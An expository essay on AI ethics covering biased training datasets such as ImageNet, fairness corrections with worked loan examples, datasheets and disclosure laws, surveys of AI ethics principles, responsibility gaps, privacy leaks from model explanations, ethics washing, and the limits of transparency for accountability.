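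On 17 September 2019, five days after an exhibition of the artists' work on training images opened in Milan, ImageNet's creators announced that they would remove 600,040 pictures. Newspapers credited the artists, but Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) say in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that they had begun the project a year earlier and had disabled downloads of most of the data in January. The team pointed out to DIYPhotography, in *Online database ImageNet to remove 600,000 images*, that this was two months before Roulette's first release. The artists may have affected the timing of the announcement, but given these dates, they probably did not cause the work.

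The team had asked twelve graduate students to judge the labels. The students marked 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories as unsafe, either because the word was offensive or because it could be if misapplied, as with religion or sexual orientation. Yang and colleagues also asked which of the remaining categories a picture could show, since nobody can see that a person is a philanthropist, for example. The pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Only 158 categories passed both tests. *An Update to the ImageNet Website and Dataset* (ImageNet, 2021) reports that the team had removed 2,702 categories by March 2021, leaving 130.

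### Can anyone classify people neutrally?

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal but doubted that it solved the problem. They argue that a training set rests on assumptions at every level: that the set of categories makes sense, that each category is real, and that a particular picture belongs in it. Someone has to decide these things, and in their view no one can do so from a neutral position. Deleting slurs or balancing skin tones therefore cannot make classification a purely technical task.

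IBM caused new harm when it tried to correct the bias in its facial recognition software. After critics showed how badly the software worked on darker skin, IBM assembled Diversity in Faces, a set of almost a million photographs. To measure diversity, it recorded the proportions of people's skulls, a practice with an ugly history in race science. It also took the photographs from Flickr without the knowledge of the people in them.

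Their argument about who decides is convincing. Twelve students from four countries chose which words were offensive, and a different twelve might have drawn the line elsewhere. But classifications aren't all equally bad. Yang and colleagues mention a system that identifies swimmers so that lifeguards can keep them safe, which is easier to defend than one that labels people as losers. People who investigate discrimination must also classify. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces into male and female while admitting that these labels leave out transgender people. They could not have found the errors without some labels of this kind.

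The psychologist Michael Lyons made a different objection. He helped create JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women making facial expressions, which Crawford and Paglen use in *Excavating AI* to explain how training sets work. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, writes that they got its purpose wrong. His group made it to study how people perceive expressions, described the expressions as posed, and never claimed that they revealed what the women felt. *Excavating AI* also grouped JAFFE with pictures taken from the internet, although the women had agreed to take part in research.

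That agreement did not cover art exhibitions. Crawford and Paglen criticised others for using faces without consent, but showed the women's pictures in Milan and Paris without asking them. Photographs of the displays spread online, and one that clearly showed a woman's face went on sale through Getty Images. The journal that published Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2021) later removed one figure and replaced part of another over concerns about copyright and consent.

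Lyons is right about consent, and his corrections undermine the essay's first example but not its findings about ImageNet. He also acknowledges that other researchers later used JAFFE as a training set, often without knowing much about the psychology of emotion. Crawford and Paglen may have blamed the wrong people for assumptions that some later users did make.

### What the data are made from

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Crawford extends the argument from datasets to the whole AI industry, which she describes as extracting minerals, labour and data, usually from people with little power to refuse. She visits a Nevada mine for lithium, which batteries need, and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where software sets the pace of work. She also examines a government collection of police mug shots that researchers use to test face recognition. The people in the photographs had no say in this, and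 some had visible injuries.

Crawford sees these as parts of one system, which mostly serves the companies and states that can afford to build it. She therefore wants people to think less about ethical principles and more about power. She would still ask what gave researchers the right to use a mug shot of someone the police later released, even if the photo were correctly labelled and part of a balanced dataset.

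The book shows what AI depends on better than it shows how much of the damage is due to AI. Phones and electric cars also use lithium, and warehouses drove their workers hard before they had this software. But the book explains why some critics distrust the phrase "biased data", which suggests that the problem is the proportions of the data and that a company could fix it by collecting more.

### Correcting before, during and after fitting

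Researchers have nevertheless developed many ways of correcting for bias. One method, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, changes how much each example counts before anyone fits the model. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past applications, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. It approved 30 from A and only 10 from B, or 40 of the 100. If approval had nothing to do with group, each group would have had 20 approvals and 30 refusals. The weight for each kind of record is the number one would have expected divided by the actual number:

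| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 30 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, refused | 20 | 30/20 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, approved | 10 | 20/10 = 2 | 20 |
| Group B, refused | 40 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 40%. If everyone in group A lives in one district and everyone in group B lives in another, a model fitted to the reweighted records using only the applicant's district will give both districts the same score. With the original records, it would have given one district 60% and the other 20%. Reweighting has removed the link between district and approval in the data, so the model no longer uses district as a substitute for group.

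But the 40% describes the weighted records, and the model's decisions may be quite different. Suppose the model uses only whether an applicant has a high income. The bank had approved 24 of the 34 high-income applicants in group A and 6 of the 10 in group B. A model trained on the original records gives people with high incomes a 68% chance of approval and everyone else 18%. After reweighting, the figures are 61% and 22%. If the bank lends to anyone above 50%, it approves the same 34 people from A and 10 from B with or without the weights.

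Reweighting also doesn't change the labels. If a prejudiced officer refused a reliable borrower from group B, her record is still marked "refused" and now counts as 0.75 of a refusal. Reweighting doesn't change anyone's recorded income either, so if group B earns less because employers discriminate, the model's predictions will still reflect that discrimination.

A second approach works during fitting. Normally the computer looks for the model with the fewest errors. It can instead look for the one that makes this total as small as possible:

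errors + λ × (gap between the groups)

The gap can be any fairness metric, and λ sets how many extra errors the bank will accept to reduce it. When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on the result. Yang and colleagues warn that such methods often increase fairness but reduce overall accuracy. Better data may avoid this tradeoff. When Microsoft, IBM and Face++ updated their products after *Gender Shades*, their overall error rates fell along with the gaps.

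The bank can also leave the model as it is and change the decisions, for example by setting a lower cut-off for group B, much as Chouldechova considered for risk scores. This method is the most direct and the easiest to apply to a model bought from another company.

All three approaches usually require knowing which group each person belongs to. American law forbids lenders from using race to score applicants and generally forbids them from asking about it, with exceptions such as home loans. The ban on asking protects applicants from prejudiced lenders, but it also makes it harder for well-meaning lenders to find out whether their models discriminate.

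Equal approval rates can hide unequal treatment too. A model might raise group B's scores for one fact and lower them for another, so that the two effects cancel out. Ferrara proposes a test in which a second model predicts each person's group from SHAP values, which estimate how much each fact contributed to the first model's score. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

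None of these corrections would have helped the hospital much if it had kept cost as its measure of need. It could have equalised predicted spending between black and white patients without finding out who was ill. It needed a different label. Choosing one takes knowledge of medicine and of how patients get care, but a computer can help compare the options. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible labels on a small sample. In this case the researchers used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active illnesses.

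### A datasheet for every dataset

The hospital's mistake would have been easier to notice if someone had written down what the algorithm was predicting and why. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first appeared in 2018, Timnit Gebru and six colleagues, including Crawford, proposed that every dataset come with such a document. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component so that engineers can use a sealed part safely without opening it.

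Their questions cover why a dataset was made, who paid for it, whom it describes and whether those people consented. They also cover who labelled the data, how much the labellers earned, and what the dataset should not be used for. Another question is whether the data might be offensive to look at. ImageNet's creators had removed some slurs in 2009, and if they had answered that question carefully, they might have found the rest ten years sooner.

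A datasheet's accuracy depends on the honesty and knowledge of the people who write it. It is also hard to write afterwards, when nobody remembers how the labels came about. Crawford and Paglen point out that deleting a bad dataset can make it harder to trace where a working system got its faults. In 2019, for example, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb, a set of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, after researchers had copied it many times.

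### What the law makes companies disclose

Datasheets are voluntary, but some disclosure of training data is now compulsory in the EU. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train any new general-purpose model, such as a large language model. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the kinds and approximate amounts of data, the names of large public datasets, and the websites that supplied the most text or images. For most companies, this means the top 10% of the domains they collected from. They do not have to list individual works.

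Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break this rule up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems that produce text, images or similar content and were released or substantially changed since 2022. The summary must state, among other things, where the data came from, whether they include personal information or copyrighted work, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. OpenAI and Anthropic posted short descriptions that named broad types of source, such as public web pages and licensed material, but did not list the datasets.

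Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets and to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. Credit bureaus and Northpointe had made much the same argument about their formulas as xAI made about its data.

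These summaries will be more useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books than to a patient or a borrower. Neither law requires them for a hospital's risk score or an ordinary credit model, since these are neither general-purpose nor generative. The AI Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems, including credit models, to examine their training data for biases and try to prevent them, but the EU has postponed this duty, along with others, to December 2027. Once it applies, developers will have to keep records for regulators, but an applicant who is refused a loan will still have no general right to see the data.

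## How did non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy join the list?

Companies, governments and charities were writing lists of principles for AI while researchers were arguing about training data. Most lists included transparency and fairness, which critics of secret scores had been demanding for years. Most also included responsibility, privacy and non-maleficence (not causing harm).

The order in which principles became common does not support the idea that non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy grew out of the demand for transparency. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 200 documents and found that the most common principles in 2014 were fairness, reliability and dignity, with transparency outside the top ten. Accountability, doing good and privacy drew more attention in 2016, accountability came first in 2017, and transparency took the lead only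 in 2018. Few organisations had published such documents by 2014, so the early rankings could easily be accidents.

### Counting principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) carried out the best-known review of AI ethics guidelines. No database of these guidelines existed, so they collected 84 documents themselves. They found 27 through web pages that collect links, 28 through Google, 17 in the references of documents they already had, and 12 by continuing to search until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 tags about ethical principles into eleven groups.

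A year later, Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, repeated the exercise with 116 documents for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes human rights. The two counts are very similar:

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Ienca and Vayena (116 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
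| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

Only the first five principles appear in more than half of the documents in both reviews, and no principle appears in all of them. American and British organisations wrote 34 of the first 84 documents, and none came from Africa or South America. Critics of black boxes wrote a few, including three reports by the AI Now Institute and a set of principles from FAT/ML. The collection also includes lists from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

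The match between the two reviews is less impressive because Ienca and Vayena used the earlier collection as one of their sources and kept its eleven groups. They also relied partly on software that counted a theme as present if any of its keywords appeared once, so a company's promise of more "choice" for its customers would count as an endorsement of freedom and autonomy.

How common a principle appears to be depends on how reviewers group related terms. Jobin and colleagues counted safety and security as part of non-maleficence. Corrêa and colleagues combined non-maleficence with beneficence and made reliability, safety and security a separate principle, which they found in 78% of their documents. This regrouping, rather than any decline in concern about harm, moved non-maleficence out of the five most common principles.

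### The same words for different promises

Jobin and colleagues thought the agreement was shallow. The organisations differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Those that promised transparency, for example, might have meant publishing source code, admitting a system's limitations, or just telling people they were dealing with AI. Data protection authorities and charities tended to recommend audits, while companies preferred technical solutions.

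Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions that look almost identical. One includes audits and people's "right to know" about an AI system. The other includes letting people look "under the hood" and giving explanations suited to each audience, but no right or audit. If a bank promised to follow the first definition, a borrower who was refused a loan could at least accuse it of breaking that promise, whereas under the second she would get a better explanation if the bank chose to provide one.

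The principles can also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who control their own data may refuse to contribute. IBM chose variety over consent when it assembled its Diversity in Faces photographs. A company that does this could cite one principle in its defense while breaking another. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines did not make clear which principle should come first.

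### What AI ethics borrowed from medicine

Non-maleficence is a term from medical ethics. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for doctors and medical researchers: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. In *AI4People* (2018), Floridi, Cowls and colleagues compared these with 47 principles from six prominent statements on AI and found that the four covered most of them. They thought medicine was a natural model because it also has to deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments.

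People sometimes write "non-malfeasance" when they mean "non-maleficence". Malfeasance is wrongdoing, usually by a public official, such as taking a bribe, while maleficence is doing harm, which people can do without breaking any rule. The hospital that used the cost of care to measure need has not been accused of malfeasance, but some of its sickest black patients still missed out on extra help.

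Avoiding harm also differs from doing good. *tachAId*, a paper on designing AI around people's needs, uses the medical definitions, in which beneficence requires helping people and non-maleficence requires only that they not be harmed. A hospital that left its algorithm switched off would harm nobody with it, but would not help anybody with it.

Floridi and colleagues added a fifth principle, "explicability". In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) define it by two questions: how does the system work, and who is responsible for the way it works? They argue that the other four principles depend on the answers. People must understand what a system does to know whether it helps or harms. They can't sensibly decide whether to delegate a choice to a machine without knowing how it would choose. And justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable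 when something goes wrong.

Explicability is the black box critique in the form of a principle, and it combines the same two complaints as Pasquale's metaphor. One objection is that if explicability matters only because it helps people follow the other principles, it seems to be a means and not a principle of its own. Medicine managed without it, but doctors can rely on clinical trials, and a named doctor answers for each prescription. Many AI systems have neither trials nor a named person who answers for their decisions, which is a good practical reason to list explicability separately even if it is philosophically redundant.

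The borrowed principles were still in use in 2025, when *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* recommended all four, plus explicability, to intensive care doctors. It compared them to the airway, breathing and circulation checks that doctors already use in an emergency.

### Which harms?

The organisations in the 2019 review mostly understood harm as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Some added hacking and cyberwarfare, a few mentioned psychological damage, economic losses or the loss of human skills, and one worried about "radical individualism".

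Much of non-maleficence overlaps with the other principles. A biased hiring program violates fairness, and if discrimination is a harm, it violates non-maleficence too. Floridi and Cowls put privacy under non-maleficence, whereas Jobin and colleagues counted it separately. Non-maleficence mainly adds physical safety and deliberate misuse, which critics of credit scores had little reason to discuss. It can also include the concerns of AI safety researchers. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, one of the six statements that Floridi and Cowls compared, include warnings about an arms race and self-improving AI.

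Floridi and Cowls noticed that the documents didn't make clear whether the duty to avoid harm fell on the people who build AI or on the technology itself. They compare this to asking whether to guard against Frankenstein or his monster. The organisations also differed on how strict the duty was. Some wrote that AI should never cause foreseeable harm, but most accepted that some damage might be unavoidable and asked developers to assess and reduce the risk. A developer of self-driving cars could satisfy the weaker version by showing that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers do, but might never be able to sell a car under the stricter one.

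### Who answers for a machine that learns?

Responsibility appeared in as many of the 84 documents as non-maleficence, but the documents rarely defined it. Some named developers as responsible, others designers, institutions or the whole industry. They also differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had already explained why it is difficult to decide who is responsible. People usually deserve blame for something only if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces these two conditions to Aristotle. When an ordinary machine fails, we can usually blame its designer or operator. But a machine that keeps learning may do things its designer did not choose and could not have predicted, so it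 seems unfair to blame the designer and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

Opacity makes the problem worse, because a developer who can't follow a model's workings has a better excuse for not knowing what it would do. Responsibility may also be hard to assign because many parties were involved. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists the possible culprits as the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the driving seat, the pedestrian and the state that had allowed the tests.

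Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people often settle such questions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a human with little control may absorb the blame. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, writes in a summary of her work that this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". A newspaper column about her idea, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies it to the pilots of an Air France jet and the safety driver in the Uber car.

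The Uber case fits her description only in part. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety procedures and reported that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. They also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. If there was an injustice, it was that nobody else was punished.

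Elish's idea is also a reason to be wary of human oversight, which many people recommend as a way to make algorithms accountable. If a bank employed a clerk to approve hundreds of automated decisions a day, the clerk could do little to improve them but would be convenient to blame for a bad one.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to close the gap or explain it away. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* (2024) describes optimists who would close it by changing the technology, what people do, or both. For example, keeping records could let investigators trace who made which decision and when. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises two more radical replies. Daniel Tigard thinks there is no gap to close once we are clear about what responsibility means, and Christian List suggests that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, much as organisations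 do. List's comparison is imperfect, because a company has money to pay fines and directors who can change its behaviour.

Kiener (2025) thinks "gap" is the wrong word, because many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes and the difficulty is dealing with them all. That fits the Uber crash well. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept conflates different problems and should be split in two. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher welcomes some gaps, because when every option is terrible, leaving the choice to a machine may spare someone the guilt.

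Matthias's argument is strongest when a developer tested a system carefully and it still did something nobody could have foreseen. It is weaker when the developer skipped the tests, or when a company chose an unpredictable system for a job that needed a predictable one. The company controlled that choice and knew the risk. Someone can owe compensation even when nobody deserves blame. Manufacturers often have to pay for injuries from a defective product whether or not they were careless, and from 9 December 2026 new EU rules extend this to software, including AI. But the rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who had been refused a loan.

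Coeckelbergh gives a different reason for explaining AI decisions. He argues that whoever uses an AI system owes reasons to the people its decisions affect, even if the user did not intend the result and could not have foreseen it. The woman refused a loan may have little interest in whether anyone at the bank is guilty. She wants someone to tell her why she was refused, and the bank owes her that explanation even if it can prove that nobody expected the model's decision.

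### When an explanation gives away a secret

Privacy was already the subject of laws when the first AI guidelines appeared, which may be why so few of the writers explained it. Ienca and Vayena found that most mentioned it only in general terms, without saying what new threat AI posed. One threat is surveillance by companies, which Pasquale described as watching their customers through a one-way mirror. AI makes it easier to identify a face or guess a secret, and people can reuse a harmless tool for a more harmful purpose. Coeckelbergh's example is medical software for recognising faces, which the police could also use.

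The public seems to rank privacy higher than guideline writers do. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that followed different principles. Overall, they most favoured privacy, fairness and transparency. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference except for responsibility.

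People who want both privacy and transparency may have to give up some of each. In 2019 Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick tested whether explanations of a model could reveal who was in its training data. If the data came from a particular hospital's patients, for example, this would reveal that someone had been treated there. A model usually fits the records it was trained on closely, so small changes to one of them hardly affect its output. Some methods explain a prediction by reporting how strongly the output responds to each fact in a person's record. Unusually small responses therefore suggest that the record was in the training data.

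An attacker who saw only these explanations could identify people in the training data about as well as one who saw the model's predictions. Explanations that pointed to influential past cases were worse for privacy, because they showed the attacker real records. The researchers could reconstruct significant parts of the dataset by requesting many of them. Minorities and people with unusual records were easier to expose, so the people with the most reason to ask for an explanation may also be most at risk when others ask for one.

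In later experiments, methods like LIME tended to leak less information, but these are the methods that a dishonest company can manipulate. Counterfactual explanations can also leak information. If someone was in the training data, the model's predictions about them may be unusually confident, so it takes a bigger change to their data to reverse the result.

The best-known defence is differential privacy, which several of the guidelines recommend. It adds random noise to a calculation so that the result hardly depends on any one person. If M is the calculation, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person's record, and S is any set of possible results, then:

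P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding someone's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. But noise usually makes a model less accurate, especially where there are few examples. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in 2019 that training a face-analysis model this way widened the accuracy gap between lighter and darker skin. Protecting privacy with noise may therefore undo some of the progress that followed *Gender Shades*.

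The conflict depends a good deal on who receives the explanation. Telling one applicant that £4,000 less debt would have got her the loan reveals very little about other customers, but letting anyone request a million explanations could reveal a lot. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, explaining CK's own score to her would have posed little danger to others. The expert also wanted her to see a list of other people's scores, which could have exposed those people, and that is a reason to let a court check the list in private.

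### Ethics washing

Some critics think the lists were never meant to change much. They use the term "ethics washing" for making ethical promises to look responsible or to put off regulation. Jobin and colleagues mentioned this suspicion in 2019, and in 2020 Ienca and Vayena warned that companies were particularly likely to promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules. Only 4.5% of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied proposed legally binding regulation, and even among government documents only 18.7% did.

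In the 2019 article "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI", Brent Mittelstadt argued that the comparison with medicine should make people less confident in the lists. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and must put the patient's interests first. They have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish them. AI developers have little of this. Their employers expect them to make money, often from people other than those the system judges, and no licensing body can stop a bad developer from working.

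A 2018 experiment supports his doubts. Researchers at North Carolina State University gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas from work. Showing some of them the ACM's code of ethics beforehand made no noticeable difference to their decisions. But the experiment tested only the effect of reading a code. A company that trained its staff to follow one, and dismissed those who did not, might get a better result.

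Others defend the principles as a step towards law. *Mapping AI Ethics*, for which Gornet, Delarue and colleagues collected 436 documents, notes that people have praised the principles as a stepping stone to binding rules but also criticised them as vague and centred on the West. Corrêa and colleagues cite Elizabeth Seger, who thinks principles are a useful starting point for discussing regulation.

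The history of the EU's AI Act supports parts of both arguments. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had worked on "red lines" that would have ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, listed these uses only as "critical concerns". Metzinger blamed pressure from industry and called the result ethics washing. But the AI Act refers to the guidelines and turns much of their content into legal duties, and since February 2025 it has banned some forms of social scoring. It does not apply to military AI, so it does not ban autonomous weapons.

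Ienca and Vayena wrote their review for a committee that was considering whether the Council of Europe needed a treaty on AI. The Council opened one for signature in September 2024, and the treaty's principles include transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.

The defenders are right that principles helped lawmakers in Europe, who might otherwise have had to start by arguing about what to regulate. This defence is weaker for the companies' lists, because most of them stayed voluntary and the companies could change them at any time.

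### Promises withdrawn

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises. Two executives explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead the development of AI.

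Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

Governments retreated as well. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor that had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The following month, the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI. The law would have helped with the problem that Matthias and Coeckelbergh describe, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

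A commitment written into law may therefore not last, but it is harder to abandon than a company's own promise. To postpone part of the AI Act, the Commission had to publish a proposal, and the European Parliament and national governments had to agree to it, which gave opponents months to object. Google only had to edit a web page to change its principles. The revised version still mentions human rights and international law, but it no longer rules out building weapons or surveillance technology.

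## Does transparency make anyone accountable?

Google changed its AI principles publicly, but nobody outside the company had the power to reverse the change. Critics of black boxes had asked for openness largely because they expected it to give outsiders some control. By 2016, several scholars who shared the critics' worries about algorithms doubted that it would.

### Seeing without knowing

In *Seeing without knowing*, first published online in December 2016, the communication scholar Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe the case for transparency as a chain of reasoning in which observing a system gives people knowledge, which lets them govern it and hold someone accountable. The idea has a long history. Sweden gave publishers a right to see government records in 1766, and in the 1790s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave".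 Ananny and Crawford cite Pasquale's book as the best example of this reasoning applied to algorithms.

In "Seeing without Knowing", Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford think transparency can fail to produce accountability because people can see a system without understanding it and understand it without being able to change it. They list ten limits of transparency, three of which concern what people can do with information once it is public. Publicity may not shame a company that has nothing to fear from it. Data brokers, for instance, have survived repeated calls for openness, partly because it is hard to trace a fact about someone back to the company that first sold it. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, and it does not necessarily create trust.

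Three more limits concern the harm that disclosure can do. It can expose vulnerable people, such as the American slaves who relied on secrecy to escape along the Underground Railroad. It can also hide the important facts among too many documents, which Pasquale called obfuscation. And a demand for openness can make total secrecy and total publication look like the only choices. Edward Snowden avoided both when he gave files on government surveillance to journalists and let them decide what the public needed to know.

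The last four concern how much anyone can learn by looking. Professionals protect their expertise and may show outsiders only part of what they do. People often need to experiment with a complex system to understand it. Some systems are hard for even their makers to understand. When Google's photo app labelled black people "gorillas" in 2015, engineers with complete access could not say exactly what had gone wrong. Systems also change, so published code may describe a version that no longer exists.

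Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it. In their view, an algorithmic system includes people, habits and institutions as well as code and data, and its power comes from the connections between them. At the bank, an investigator might ask who chose the cut-off of 500, whether loan officers ever overrule it, which other companies receive the score, and who could change any of this. If nobody understands the system well enough to explain its failures, she might also ask whether anyone should have built it.

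The list works well as a warning, although some of the ten limits apply mainly to badly designed disclosure. Requiring a short, readable summary, for example, would deal with the flood of documents. Their proposal also depends on transparency more than it first appears to, because an investigator who wants to study the bank as a whole needs more information from it than one who only wants to see the formula. Only the bank knows, for instance, how often its officers overrule the score. Crawford herself still supported disclosure. A year later, the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, demanded that public agencies open their systems to auditing.

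### Open code with a hole in it

A month before that article appeared, danah boyd, the founder of the research institute Data & Society, told a meeting at the European Parliament that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope". boyd (2016), in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in security software used by hundreds of thousands of web servers. The code was public, everyone agreed on what it should do, and many businesses had good reason to want it free of faults. Yet the flaw entered the code in 2011 and nobody reported it until 2014.

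Heartbleed shows that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will check it. But only one person was working full-time on the software, so it may be better evidence of a shortage of paid reviewers than of a problem with openness. Once researchers had found the flaw, the public code let anyone confirm it and examine the repair.

boyd's other examples raise different problems. Facebook's News Feed ranks posts by comparing each user with others, so its code would reveal little without everyone's data, and publishing the data would violate their privacy. Shop workers suffer when scheduling software gives them irregular shifts, but the software is doing what the retailer asked for, which was to spread labour as efficiently as possible. boyd thinks people must first decide which values a system should serve, because programmers can't build in a fairness that nobody has defined. The COMPAS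 dispute supports her on this point, since both sides had the same figures and disagreed about what fairness required. But they could only have that argument because ProPublica had obtained the figures.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) wanted to hold organisations to their rules without making them publish the rules. Their co-author Solon Barocas had helped to start the FAT/ML workshop. Kroll and colleagues point out that tax authorities have good reason to hide the signs of fraud they look for, and that publishing a rule doesn't assure people that an official used it in their case. They call this missing assurance "procedural regularity", which means that the organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

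Their first tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. If the bank wants to keep Model A secret, it feeds the formula and a long random number, the key, into a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the bank cannot find a different formula and key that would produce the same string. If a court later orders the bank to reveal the formula and key, anyone can run the function again and check the result against the published string.

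The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For each applicant, the bank would use three commitments:

- A, to its formula
- B, to the facts about the applicant
- C, to the result

The proof shows that applying the formula in A to the facts in B gives the result in C. If every applicant's proof uses the same A, the bank must have used the same formula for all of them. A proof can also show that a result would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

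Kroll and colleagues apply these methods to the lottery in which the US State Department awards up to 50,000 residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it, and a programming error spoiled the results of the 2012 lottery. Publishing the code would not show whether officials had rigged a draw, because the program draws new random numbers each time it runs, so nobody can repeat the draw. Publishing the names would violate the applicants' privacy. Instead, the department could commit to its code and the list of applications, and then generate all its random numbers from a single starting number chosen at a public ceremony. An auditor could then repeat the draw exactly. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it would still be hard to prove that officials had not added fake applications.

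*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) considers similar methods for other situations, such as applying for a loan without revealing as much personal information.

This approach deals well with the suspicion that a bank applies a different rule to some customers. It does not show whether the rule is a good one, and Kroll and colleagues do not claim that it does. If the bank used Model B, it could prove that it had scored everyone by their months at an address. The woman it refused would know that the bank had followed its rule, but she could not object to the rule because she had never seen it.

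Defenders of transparency can reply that people need to know something about a decision before they can contest it, which is why the EU's highest court interpreted the GDPR as including a right to an explanation. They can also say that the critics are attacking a view few people hold. Kroll and colleagues present their work as a challenge to the "dominant position" that transparency will solve these problems, but Pasquale had called transparency only an interim step towards intelligibility, and he also wanted regulators and penalties.

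### A fraud detector that nobody could check

The defenders' best case is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch system that was shut down partly because of its secrecy. It combined records from local councils, the tax office and benefit agencies to pick out people worth investigating for fraud. Before 2010, Dutch investigators had linked records in a predecessor they called the "black box".

The model gave people points for each sign of risk and reported anyone whose total passed a cut-off. The government kept the signs and the points secret, though it gave a few examples, such as renting several lock-up garages and registering multiple vehicles in a short time. Agencies could use a report for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it was about. The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods.

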